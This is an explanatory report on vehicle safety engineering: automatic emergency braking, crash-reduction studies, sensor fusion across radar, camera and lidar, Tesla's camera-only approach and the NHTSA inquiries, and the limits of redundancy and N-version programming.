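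Engineers eased the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards in part by using several thresholds. A mistaken warning does little harm, and a driver may not notice pre-charged brakes, so the system can do both on weaker evidence than full braking requires. Volvo let drivers choose among three levels of sensitivity for the warning, but set a stricter standard for braking, which happened "only if both sensors agree that the situation is critical". Requiring the radar and the camera to agree filters out false detections by one sensor, but it also misses hazards that only one can detect. False activations still happened, and in 2012 Volvo sent its American dealers a service bulletin titled *Unexpected City Safety interventions*.

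Waiting also helps, because the evidence improves as the gap closes. Half a second later, the driver who meant to overtake has begun to steer and the one reading a message hasn't. The car has time to wait that half second at low speed, but at 62 mph it has to decide while the two drivers' behavior still differs only slightly. More capable sensors and software help by distinguishing them earlier.

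AI companies face the same choice when they put a filter in front of a model to block dangerous requests. A lower threshold for blocking stops more people who want to make a weapon, but it also blocks more chemistry students. Since nearly all requests are harmless, most of the requests that a fairly accurate filter blocks can still be harmless. To make the model more useful without letting more dangerous requests through, a company has to build a better filter rather than loosen the existing one.

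### Rear-end crashes

In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, a study for IIHS, Cicchino (2017) counted police-reported crashes in 22 American states from 2010 to 2014. For most systems, she compared vehicles of the same model with and without the option. Volvo's City Safety was standard equipment, so she compared Volvos that had it with similar luxury vehicles from other makers.

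| Change in crashes per insured vehicle per year | Warning only | Low-speed braking without a warning | Warning plus braking at higher speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Being hit from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

A warning alone achieved more than half of the reduction in crashes, which suggests that many drivers only need to look up. The drawback shown in the bottom right figure may arise because a car that stops abruptly leaves less room for the driver behind, but this doesn't explain the reduction with low-speed braking. People who pay extra for a safety option may also be more careful drivers already, and statistical controls may not fully remove that difference.

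Much larger studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data through MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Its first study, in 2022, covered model years 2015 to 2020 and found a 50 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) extended the work to 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

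Crash reports don't show how far each car had driven, so the analysts needed another way to measure exposure. They used crashes in which the vehicle was hit from behind, on the assumption that its own AEB has little influence on those. Vehicles with AEB had hit another car 115,248 times and been hit 364,432 times. For vehicles without it, the figures were 467,649 and 618,350. The ratio between the two groups is

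$$\frac{115{,}248 / 364{,}432}{467{,}649 / 618{,}350} \approx 0.42$$

which would mean a reduction of 58 percent. After adjustment for such things as driver age, weather, type of vehicle and model year, the estimate was 49 percent.

This method overstates AEB's benefit if cars with AEB get hit from behind more often, as Cicchino found for some of them. If AEB prevented 40 percent of striking crashes but raised the number of struck ones by 20 percent, the ratio would be 0.6/1.2, and the analysts would report a 50 percent reduction. But NHTSA's *PARTS*, an overview of the partnership's research, describes a check that used the mileage of individual vehicles instead. It gave a reduction of 50 percent, compared with 48 percent by the usual method, so the bias is probably small.

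The systems have improved modestly. The reduction in crashes was 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. Hardly any recent vehicles lack AEB, so for this comparison PARTS had to assume that other improvements in new vehicles continued after 2019 at their earlier pace.

AEB worked less well in the dark, in the wet, on bends and for older drivers. It also worked less well when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry, and in heavy vehicles, where the reduction in crashes shrank by about 4 percentage points for every additional 1,000 pounds. The reduction was also smaller on roads with low speed limits, which doesn't fit the physics very well, though many crashes on fast roads may happen in slow queues. Test results predicted performance on the road better than they had for anti-lock brakes, and car models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also prevented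 fewer real crashes.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to estimate the effect by crash severity. AEB prevented 55 percent of front-to-rear crashes with at least a moderate injury, but only 42 percent of those that killed or seriously injured someone. For these most serious crashes, the estimate rose from 36 percent in the oldest vehicles to 44 percent in the newest, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysts only had records of which vehicles left the factory with AEB, so these figures include cars whose drivers had switched it off.

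Only about 1 percent of the front-to-rear crashes in the data caused a death or serious injury. Halving the number of these crashes spares many people whiplash and repair bills, but it can't reduce the national death rate by much.

### Pedestrians

Pedestrians made up nearly a fifth of American road deaths in 2019, and AEB has helped them less. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes another study by Cicchino, of nearly 1,500 crashes involving 2017 to 2020 models. Vehicles whose AEB could detect pedestrians hit them 27 percent less often than the same models without it. Cicchino had details of the conditions for about 650 of the crashes. In these, the reduction was 32 percent in daylight and 33 percent under artificial lighting, but there was no reduction on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the vehicle was turning.

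PARTS found a much smaller overall effect in its first 2025 study, a 9 percent reduction with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 14. The study also counted cyclists and people on scooters. Many of the systems may not have been designed to detect them, which might explain part of the gap. The IIHS estimate comes from far fewer crashes and is probably less precise. PARTS didn't find that darkness made a difference, but it had too few pedestrian crashes to rule out a difference.

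The IIHS finding about lighting matters most for deaths. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, where the systems Cicchino studied had virtually no effect. Some newer models did better on a dark test track in 2022, but NHTSA's tests of 2025 models show that low light is still a problem.

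## What do radar, cameras and lidar add to one another?

Automatic braking does badly on unlit roads largely because of its cameras. A camera emits no light of its own, so at night it depends on street lamps and headlights. Radar and lidar send out their own signals and time the echoes, so they work as well at night as by day, but each has other weaknesses. Most developers of automated cars therefore use several kinds of sensor and combine the readings into one estimate of the surroundings, a method called sensor fusion. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that the other sensors make a car less safe.

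### How each sensor measures

A car's radar typically sends out radio waves about 4 millimetres long. An echo from 100 metres away returns after two-thirds of a microsecond, and the delay gives the distance. If the gap is closing, the echo also comes back at a slightly higher frequency. This Doppler shift is

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed and $\lambda$ the wavelength. For a car closing on a lorry at 13.9 metres per second, it comes to about 7,000 hertz, which is easy to measure. Radar therefore reads closing speed directly, in a small fraction of a second. Fog hardly affects it, because the droplets are far smaller than the waves.

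Radar is poor at distinguishing shapes. An antenna of width $D$ can't separate objects closer together than an angle of roughly $\lambda/D$, where $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is about 0.04 radians, or 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is wider than a motorway lane. Older car radars were even worse at judging height. A bridge, a road sign, a drain cover and a broken-down lorry all approach a moving car at the car's own speed, and these radars could not tell which of them was in the way. Designers often made the radar discard returns from stationary objects. This worked well enough for cruise control, which mostly follows moving traffic, but it meant the radar did not report some of the most dangerous obstacles.

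Cameras have the opposite strengths. If a camera spreads 2,000 pixels over a 50-degree view, each pixel covers about 4 centimetres at 100 metres, enough to place a car in its lane and often to tell a cyclist from a post. Only a camera can read a sign or the colour of a traffic light. But a single image doesn't record distance. A car that fills 77 pixels could be 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres away, or 1.94 metres wide and 54 metres away. Software can narrow down the distance using other cues, such as how the image changes as the car moves, but that takes time. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the camera-guided Mercedes saloons that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns tested on motorways in the mid-1990s, at up to 130 km/h. They needed several video frames to judge a distance, which made them dangerous when another car cut in.

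Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels, and a white lorry has little contrast against a bright sky. Fog scatters light on its way to the lens, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. When visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 22 percent of its contrast.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, usually while sweeping the beam across the scene. Because the beam is narrow, lidar can produce a detailed three-dimensional map of points, accurate to a few centimetres in good conditions. The map doesn't show colours or the writing on signs, and most lidars have to infer speed from successive positions. Fog weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back, so in the example above only about 5 percent of the usual echo returns from 50 metres. The fog also creates false echoes. Heavy rain and snow cause similar problems.

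Price was long the main objection to lidar. Boss, the Carnegie Mellon University car that won a 2007 race for driverless vehicles in a mock city, carried 11 lidars. Miller puts the cost of its sensors at more than $250,000. According to Teslarati, a Tesla news site, Uber's chief executive said in August 2025 that a solid-state lidar cost $500.

### Combining two measurements

More sensors don't help much unless the software can reconcile their readings. Miller compares two driverless vehicles that entered desert races held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm had cameras, lidar and radar in 2004 and got stuck on a rock after 7.4 miles. Stanford's Stanley had much the same kinds of sensors in 2005 and finished all 132 miles. Miller credits Stanley's ability to fuse the readings, though an extra year of work on everything else must have helped too.

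The simplest form of fusion is a weighted average. Suppose a camera puts the car ahead at 50 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, and radar puts it at 47 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight of one over its squared error (its variance):

$$\hat{x} = \frac{50/4^2 + 47/1^2}{1/4^2 + 1/1^2} \approx 47.2 \text{ m}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/4^2 + 1/1^2}} \approx 0.97 \text{ m}$$

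The camera has barely improved the radar's estimate, reducing the error from 1 metre to 0.97, whereas a second radar would have reduced it to 0.71. A camera is worth adding for sideways position, where it might be accurate to 0.1 metres and the radar only to 0.8.

| | Error in distance | Error in sideways position |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 4 m | 0.1 m |
| Radar | 1 m | 0.8 m |
| Two radars | 0.71 m | 0.57 m |
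| Camera and radar | 0.97 m | 0.099 m |

A camera and radar together measure distance about as well as the radar alone, and sideways position about as well as the camera alone. A braking system needs both measurements, because a car 47 metres ahead is harmless if it is in the next lane.

Averaging the readings works only if they refer to the same object. If the camera sees a car at 50 metres and the radar picks up a bridge at 80 metres, the formula puts the car at 78 metres. To prevent this, software checks whether the readings differ by more than their errors can explain. The combined error here is about 4 metres, so a gap of 3 metres is consistent with a single object, but a gap of 30 metres suggests two.

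The stated errors also have to be right. If fog or a fault raised the radar's real error to 10 metres while the software still assumed 1, the fused distance would typically be off by more than 9 metres, compared with 4 for the camera alone. So a second sensor can make an estimate worse, but only when the software gives it too much weight.

A moving car takes new measurements many times a second, and a Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, repeats the weighted average each time. If the gap was 47.2 metres and is closing at 10 metres per second, the filter first predicts that it will be 46.2 metres a tenth of a second later. The prediction is a little less certain than the estimate it came from, because the other driver may have braked, so the filter raises the error from 0.97 to, say, 1.1 metres. It then treats the prediction as one more measurement and averages it with the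 next reading. If the radar now reports 45.9 metres, the new estimate is 46.0, with an error of about 0.74. When a sensor drops out for a moment, the filter keeps predicting with a growing error, so it doesn't lose track of a car hidden by a lorry's spray for half a second.

### Raw data or finished detections

In the easiest arrangement to build, each sensor's own software produces a list of objects and a central computer matches the lists. A carmaker can then buy the radar from one supplier and the camera from another, test each separately and see which one made a mistake. But each sensor's software discards weak evidence before the central computer can compare it with evidence from the other sensors.

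Suppose each sensor reports an object only when the signal is at least 2 standard deviations above the noise. A pedestrian in dark clothes produces a signal of 1.5 in both the camera and the radar. Neither sensor reports the pedestrian, so the central computer has nothing to match. A system that combined the underlying signals would get $(1.5 + 1.5)/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$, which is above the threshold.

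Fusing raw data recovers such cases but requires more computing and stricter engineering. Engineers must align the sensors with one another and synchronise their clocks. At 100 km/h, a timing mismatch of 20 milliseconds shifts an object by more than half a metre. A neural network trained on all the data together may also come to rely on one sensor, so that nobody discovers how badly the network drives without that sensor until the sensor fails.

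### When one sensor reports an obstacle and the other doesn't

A car can average two sensors' distance estimates, but it can't average their reports when one detects a lorry and the other doesn't. Suppose that each sensor misses 5 percent of hazards and reports a hazard in 1 percent of ambiguous but harmless scenes. Suppose also, optimistically, that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Hazards missed | Harmless scenes in which the car brakes |
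|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Brake if either reports a hazard | 0.25% | 2% |
| Brake only if both do | 9.75% | 0.01% |

With 1,000 such harmless scenes for every real hazard, a car brakes falsely about 20 times per hazard under the "either" rule and about once per ten hazards under the "both" rule. This is the threshold trade-off again. Volvo chose the "both" rule for its early system, but a designer with two sensors has better options than these two rules.

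A better rule is to weigh each sensor's report, or lack of one, by how strong the evidence is in the present conditions. On the same figures, a radar report multiplies the odds of a hazard by 95. In clear weather the camera would almost certainly detect a real lorry, so its failure to do so divides the odds by about 20, leaving a chance of around 1 in 200 that the lorry exists. In fog the camera might detect only a fifth of lorries, so the lack of a detection is weak evidence against one, and the chance is about 1 in 14. Neither figure justifies an immediate emergency stop, but 1 in 14 is a good reason to slow down and take another measurement. A few more consistent echoes would settle whether the lorry is there. This rule works only if the car can detect when its camera can't see well.

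### Tesla removes the radar

Tesla had rejected lidar well before it gave up radar. Miller recounts that at an investor event in April 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave the reasons. Karpathy argued that people drive with their eyes and a brain, and that engineers designed roads, signs and traffic lights for human vision, so the information needed for driving is visual. He considered lidar a shortcut that gave developers a false sense of progress.

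Tesla's approach was also cheaper. Miller estimates that cameras and computing added perhaps $2,000 to a Tesla at the time, while a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, might carry more than $100,000 of equipment. Tesla could therefore sell the hardware to ordinary drivers and learn from their journeys. By 2019 it had over a billion miles of data from cars with Autopilot, its system for adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Tesla used the data to find situations its networks handled badly, collect similar examples from the fleet and retrain the networks.

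In May 2021 Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y without radar, and the Model S and Model X followed in 2022. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that in summer 2021 a new version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which extends Autopilot to city streets but still requires driver supervision, also stopped using radar. Electrek (2025) mentions reports that Tesla's engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar and that he overruled them.

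Removing radar reduced performance somewhat at first. Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 mph on cars without radar until May 2022 (Electrek, 2022). In October 2022 the company began removing the ultrasonic parking sensors too. Thubron, in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*, relays Tesla's claim that the camera-only Model 3 and Model Y had kept or improved their active safety ratings. Those ratings are evidence of how well the cars brake for a visible target, but they are little evidence of how the cars perform in fog or low sun, because testers run the standard tests in clear weather.

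Musk restated his case against lidar and radar in August 2025, in reply to the Uber chief executive, who had said he thought combining cameras, radar and lidar was the right solution but "could be proven wrong". Musk wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention": "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla's cars had become safer once the company concentrated on vision. He also said Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that this was wrong, because Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, though without paying passengers.

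The answer to Musk's question is to give more weight to whichever sensor is more reliable for the quantity being measured in the current conditions. Disagreement between sensors is a real engineering problem, and an old radar with many unexplained echoes may well have been more trouble than it was worth. But removing the radar doesn't correct the camera's errors, so if the camera misses a lorry, the car no longer has radar evidence to contradict it.

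The comparison with human drivers shows that vision can be enough to drive on ordinary roads, but it is weaker than it sounds. People crash in glare and fog, and supporters of automated cars usually hope the cars will be safer than human drivers. Miller also notes that the human eye has separate receptors for dim light, which cameras lack.

### Needless braking

After Tesla removed the radar, drivers began to complain that their cars braked for no reason. NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counts 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3s and Model Ys, and estimates that there were 416,000 of these cars.

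NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, after more than four years. It covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, most of which came from Tesla's own files. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows across the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no collisions. The fault lay in adaptive cruise control and the systems built on it, not in automatic emergency braking.

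Some of Tesla's data showed behaviour that "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The agency did not say that the transition caused the braking, and complaints are an unreliable measure because they rose after news reports and after the inquiry opened. The link is still plausible, because a shadow returns no radar echo. Tesla released software aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

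This is the best evidence in Tesla's favour. If losing the radar did cause the braking, better software seems to have made up for most of the loss without the radar. But some drivers may have stopped reporting the braking. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated danger, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

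Because a shadow is visible in the camera image, software can learn that it is harmless. When glare or dust hides the car ahead, the image contains much less information that the software can use to detect the car.

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating four crashes of Teslas using FSD in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that when Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes of the same kind in Tesla's answers to the agency. In each, FSD had lost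 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on a software update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla said it had solved the glare problem with "direct photon-counting". As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the software update or to which cars.

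The agency then raised the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. The new investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is looking at six more incidents. The count of nine crashes is probably too low, because gaps in Tesla's data made it impossible to identify every crash with FSD engaged.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The title suggests that radar helped, but the document's contents aren't public, and the title could refer to one narrow test. Tesla asked for more time to answer this question and seven others, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*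 (2026) gave it until 23 September. The investigation appeared to still be open in early December.

NHTSA is examining whether FSD fails to detect when its cameras can't see and warn the driver in time, not whether cars need radar. A camera-only car that recognised fog early and handed over control could satisfy the agency completely. But handing over control requires a driver. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which Miller describes as having eight cameras and no radar or lidar. It also has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). So it can only slow down or stop when its cameras can't see.

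Stopping can also be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged when the crashes happened. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sensors were involved.

### The cars with more sensors

Waymo's engineers have kept all three kinds of sensor. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard engineering there, told Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, that lidar and radar matter to safety "under all conditions", not only in bad weather. Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm, describes examples Waymo showed in May 2025 in which the full set of sensors had helped its cars avoid pedestrians. Waymo chose these examples itself, so they can't show how often the extra sensors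 make the difference.

Nvidia's reference design for carmakers, Hyperion, combines cameras, radars, lidars and ultrasonic sensors. NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report* assigns object detection and classification to the camera and high-resolution 3D perception to the lidar, and lists radar as "additional diversity and redundancy". The design applies Huang's principle from the cockpit to hardware. Musk shares Huang's confidence in capable AI but expects it to make sensors other than cameras unnecessary. Nvidia sells carmakers the computers that process all this data, so it has a commercial reason to favour designs with many sensors, just as Tesla has one to favour cheaper designs.

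### Why the crash data don't settle it

Radar measures closing speed through fog that blinds a camera, and cameras capture details of a scene that radar can't. The NHTSA documents report that Teslas crashed in conditions where this difference matters, and that the software meant to detect those conditions often failed. In the crashes where FSD never detected a vehicle ahead, a good modern radar would quite likely have helped, though an older one that discarded stationary returns might not have. Tesla was still fitting radar in 2016 and 2019, when Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white lorries that their vision systems had missed. Miller counts these two fatal Florida crashes against the camera-only approach, but they show that a second sensor doesn't help if the system doesn't act on its data.

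None of this shows which approach causes fewer crashes per mile. Waymo's crash record alone isn't enough to tell, because Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel in areas the company has chosen and mapped, while FSD runs on almost any road with a driver who can step in. The two also differ in their computers and software, so if one fleet crashes less, lidar is only one possible reason.

A fairer test would compare Teslas of the same model built just before and just after Tesla removed the radar, as NHTSA has done for anti-lock brakes. But Tesla soon stopped using radar in FSD even in cars that had it, so the two groups differed only briefly. Tesla's internal tests may be more informative. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for any tests that Tesla ran in poor visibility before or after the change, and for any comparisons of how the versions performed.

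## When does a second, different system make the whole safer?

Radar can back up a camera in fog, but a second camera would fail too. A backup helps only if whatever disables the first component leaves the second one working.

Car brakes have two hydraulic circuits, so a driver who loses one to a leak can still stop, though over a longer distance. The second circuit is less help against old brake fluid, which has absorbed water and can boil on a long descent. Garages change the fluid in both circuits at the same time, so it ages together and both circuits can lose pressure on the same hill. Electric power steering often has two sets of motor windings, each with its own processor, so the driver keeps part of the assistance if one set fails. Airliners have redundancy because two pilots back up each other and the autopilot. Many airlines add diversity by serving the pilots different meals, so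 that one bad dish can't make both ill.

### Stopping safely or carrying on

If a system has a harmless state to fall back on, two redundant channels are enough, since nobody needs to know at once which one is wrong. Engineers call such designs fail-safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes railway signals around Gothenburg that ran on two separately written programs and turned red if the programs disagreed. Two programs also controlled the flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. A lasting disagreement disconnected the system, which was acceptable because the crew could land without it.

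A driverless car at 100 km/h can't switch itself off when something fails, because it has to keep steering and braking until it has stopped somewhere reasonably safe. Engineers call a system that can keep working in this way fail-operational. If the car's two channels disagree, it still has to act on one of them, so designers either add a third channel and take a majority vote or give each channel a way to detect its own faults. According to NVIDIA, a Level 2 system can return control to the driver after a failure, while a Level 3 or 4 system must continue to operate safely until it reaches a state of minimal risk. More automation therefore removes the attentive driver as a backup, and engineers have to build a replacement.

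### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a common power supply. With $p$ for the failure rate of one channel and $\beta$ for the shared portion, the chance of a joint failure is

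$$P = \beta p + \left((1-\beta)\,p\right)^2 = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 \approx \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

This is still twenty times better than a single channel, but about fifty times worse than if the channels failed independently. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the first term. Adding another channel would not reduce that term if the shared cause disables the new channel too.

| Failures with a shared cause | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
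|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

If 5 percent of each channel's failures come from shared causes, halving those causes nearly halves the joint failures, while adding a third channel reduces them by about 2 percent. Shared causes can also lie outside the design, as when many carmakers bought airbag inflators with the same fault from Takata.

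Assuming that systems fail independently is tempting because it greatly reduces the testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one example, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for luck, the paper estimates their failure rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two will miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, a hundred times as many as the sensor test.

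But suppose some condition blinds two of the sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000. The vote would fail about ten times as often as the engineers calculated, and there would be a 90 percent chance that none of their 1,000 encounters included that condition. Werling and colleagues treat independence only as a first approximation. Their framework includes a later analysis of dependence, and in their example engineers train each sensor's neural network on separate data to make simultaneous failures less likely.

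### Two lesser parts for one demanding job

The car industry's main standard for faults in electronics and software, ISO 26262, has a formal rule for redundancy. Engineers first rate each hazard on three scales: severity (how badly it could injure someone, S1 to S3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, E1 to E4) and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm, C1 to C3). A table converts the ratings into an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

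Werling and colleagues rate the hazard of an automated car failing to avoid a vehicle stopped partly in its lane. A crash could kill (S3), the situation is fairly rare (E2), and the car will hit the obstacle unless the system reacts (C3). These ratings add up to 8, so the requirement to avoid the crash gets level B. For software, the level determines how rigorously engineers must design, review and test it. The level doesn't guarantee a failure rate, because engineers have no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically.

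Decomposition lets engineers meet a high-level requirement with two lower-level components. Two level B components can together satisfy a level D requirement, as can a C and an A. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the components' levels add up to the level required. Adding levels resembles multiplying probabilities. If each level stood for a tenfold reduction in risk, two independent level B components would each reduce risk a hundredfold, and together they would reduce it ten-thousandfold.

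This only works if the components are independent, so engineers must show that no single fault, such as a failed power supply or a bug in shared software, can disable both. Each component must also be able to meet the original safety requirement alone. None of BMW's sensor channels could do so, because no camera, radar or lidar detects every obstacle. Engineers therefore had to develop every channel to the original level despite the vote. Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard. The rule is much better suited to a component that works until it breaks than to one that is occasionally wrong when nothing has broken.

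### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A second copy of a program contains the same bugs as the first. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. Its promise of very high reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

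Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption in 1986. They asked 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and work out 241 yes-or-no results, the last of which was whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

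The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. To find out how often independent programs would fail together, Knight and Leveson calculated the chance that none fails on a given case ($P_0$) and the chance that exactly one does ($P_1$). The rest is the chance that two or more fail:

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance can't explain it. Two programs failed on 551 of those inputs, three failed on 343, and eight of the 27 programs failed on two of them.

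Some students had made the same mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 degrees if that point is at one end and 180 if it is between the other two. More than one student forgot the second case. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and every common fault Knight and Leveson had examined appeared in programs from both universities. They later found that programs could also fail together because of different faults in unrelated parts of the code.

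Even when programmers work separately, their programs will fail together more often than chance predicts if some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of cases are hard, each program fails on a random tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 cases, but two programs fail together on $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ of them, or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in a million cases, a hundredth as often.

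### What the critics got right

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used students, a small problem and a casual development process. They expected a more disciplined process to remove most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics favoured. Its analysts, including one of those critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

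Voting can be worthwhile even when the programs' failures aren't independent, and Knight and Leveson's own data support this. Their single programs failed on average 700 times per million runs, while groups of three with a majority vote failed 40 times per million, about 18 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed only about once per million. In NASA's experiment, voting reduced the average failure rate from 6,000 per million to 200 per million. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on voting for extreme reliability, but they never said that it doesn't work. They also noted that hardly anyone had checked whether the same money would do more good if spent on testing or formal proof.

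Independence is also hardest to check when a system must be extremely reliable. American aviation rules in effect allow a critical system one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. A designer can show that two programs are different, but can't run them long enough to show that they never fail together.

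*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment by giving the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from five suppliers, working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many programs had used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs by different agents in different languages often failed on the same inputs.

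Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, so voting did much less to correct the mistakes that the programs shared. But no group of three failed more than 419 times, so voting still helps anyone who can't tell in advance which program is the bad one.

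### A learned driver beside a rule-based one

Nvidia's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA applies the same idea to a car on sale today. Nvidia says an "end-to-end" model, a neural network that turns sensor data into a driving path, does the core driving. A classical safety stack runs in parallel and adds guardrails. In S&P Global Mobility's *Q&A with NVIDIA*, Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, calls the combination "diversity for redundancy". According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), the car picks whichever system's path is safer and more comfortable, usually the AI's.

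The two stacks should have different weaknesses. The network can cope with a double-parked van in a layout that no programmer anticipated. The classical stack's rules can keep the car away from every object it has detected, even when the network has learned something odd, and engineers can inspect those rules line by line. The classical stack also has its own perception software, so it may still detect a lorry that the network mistakes for sky.

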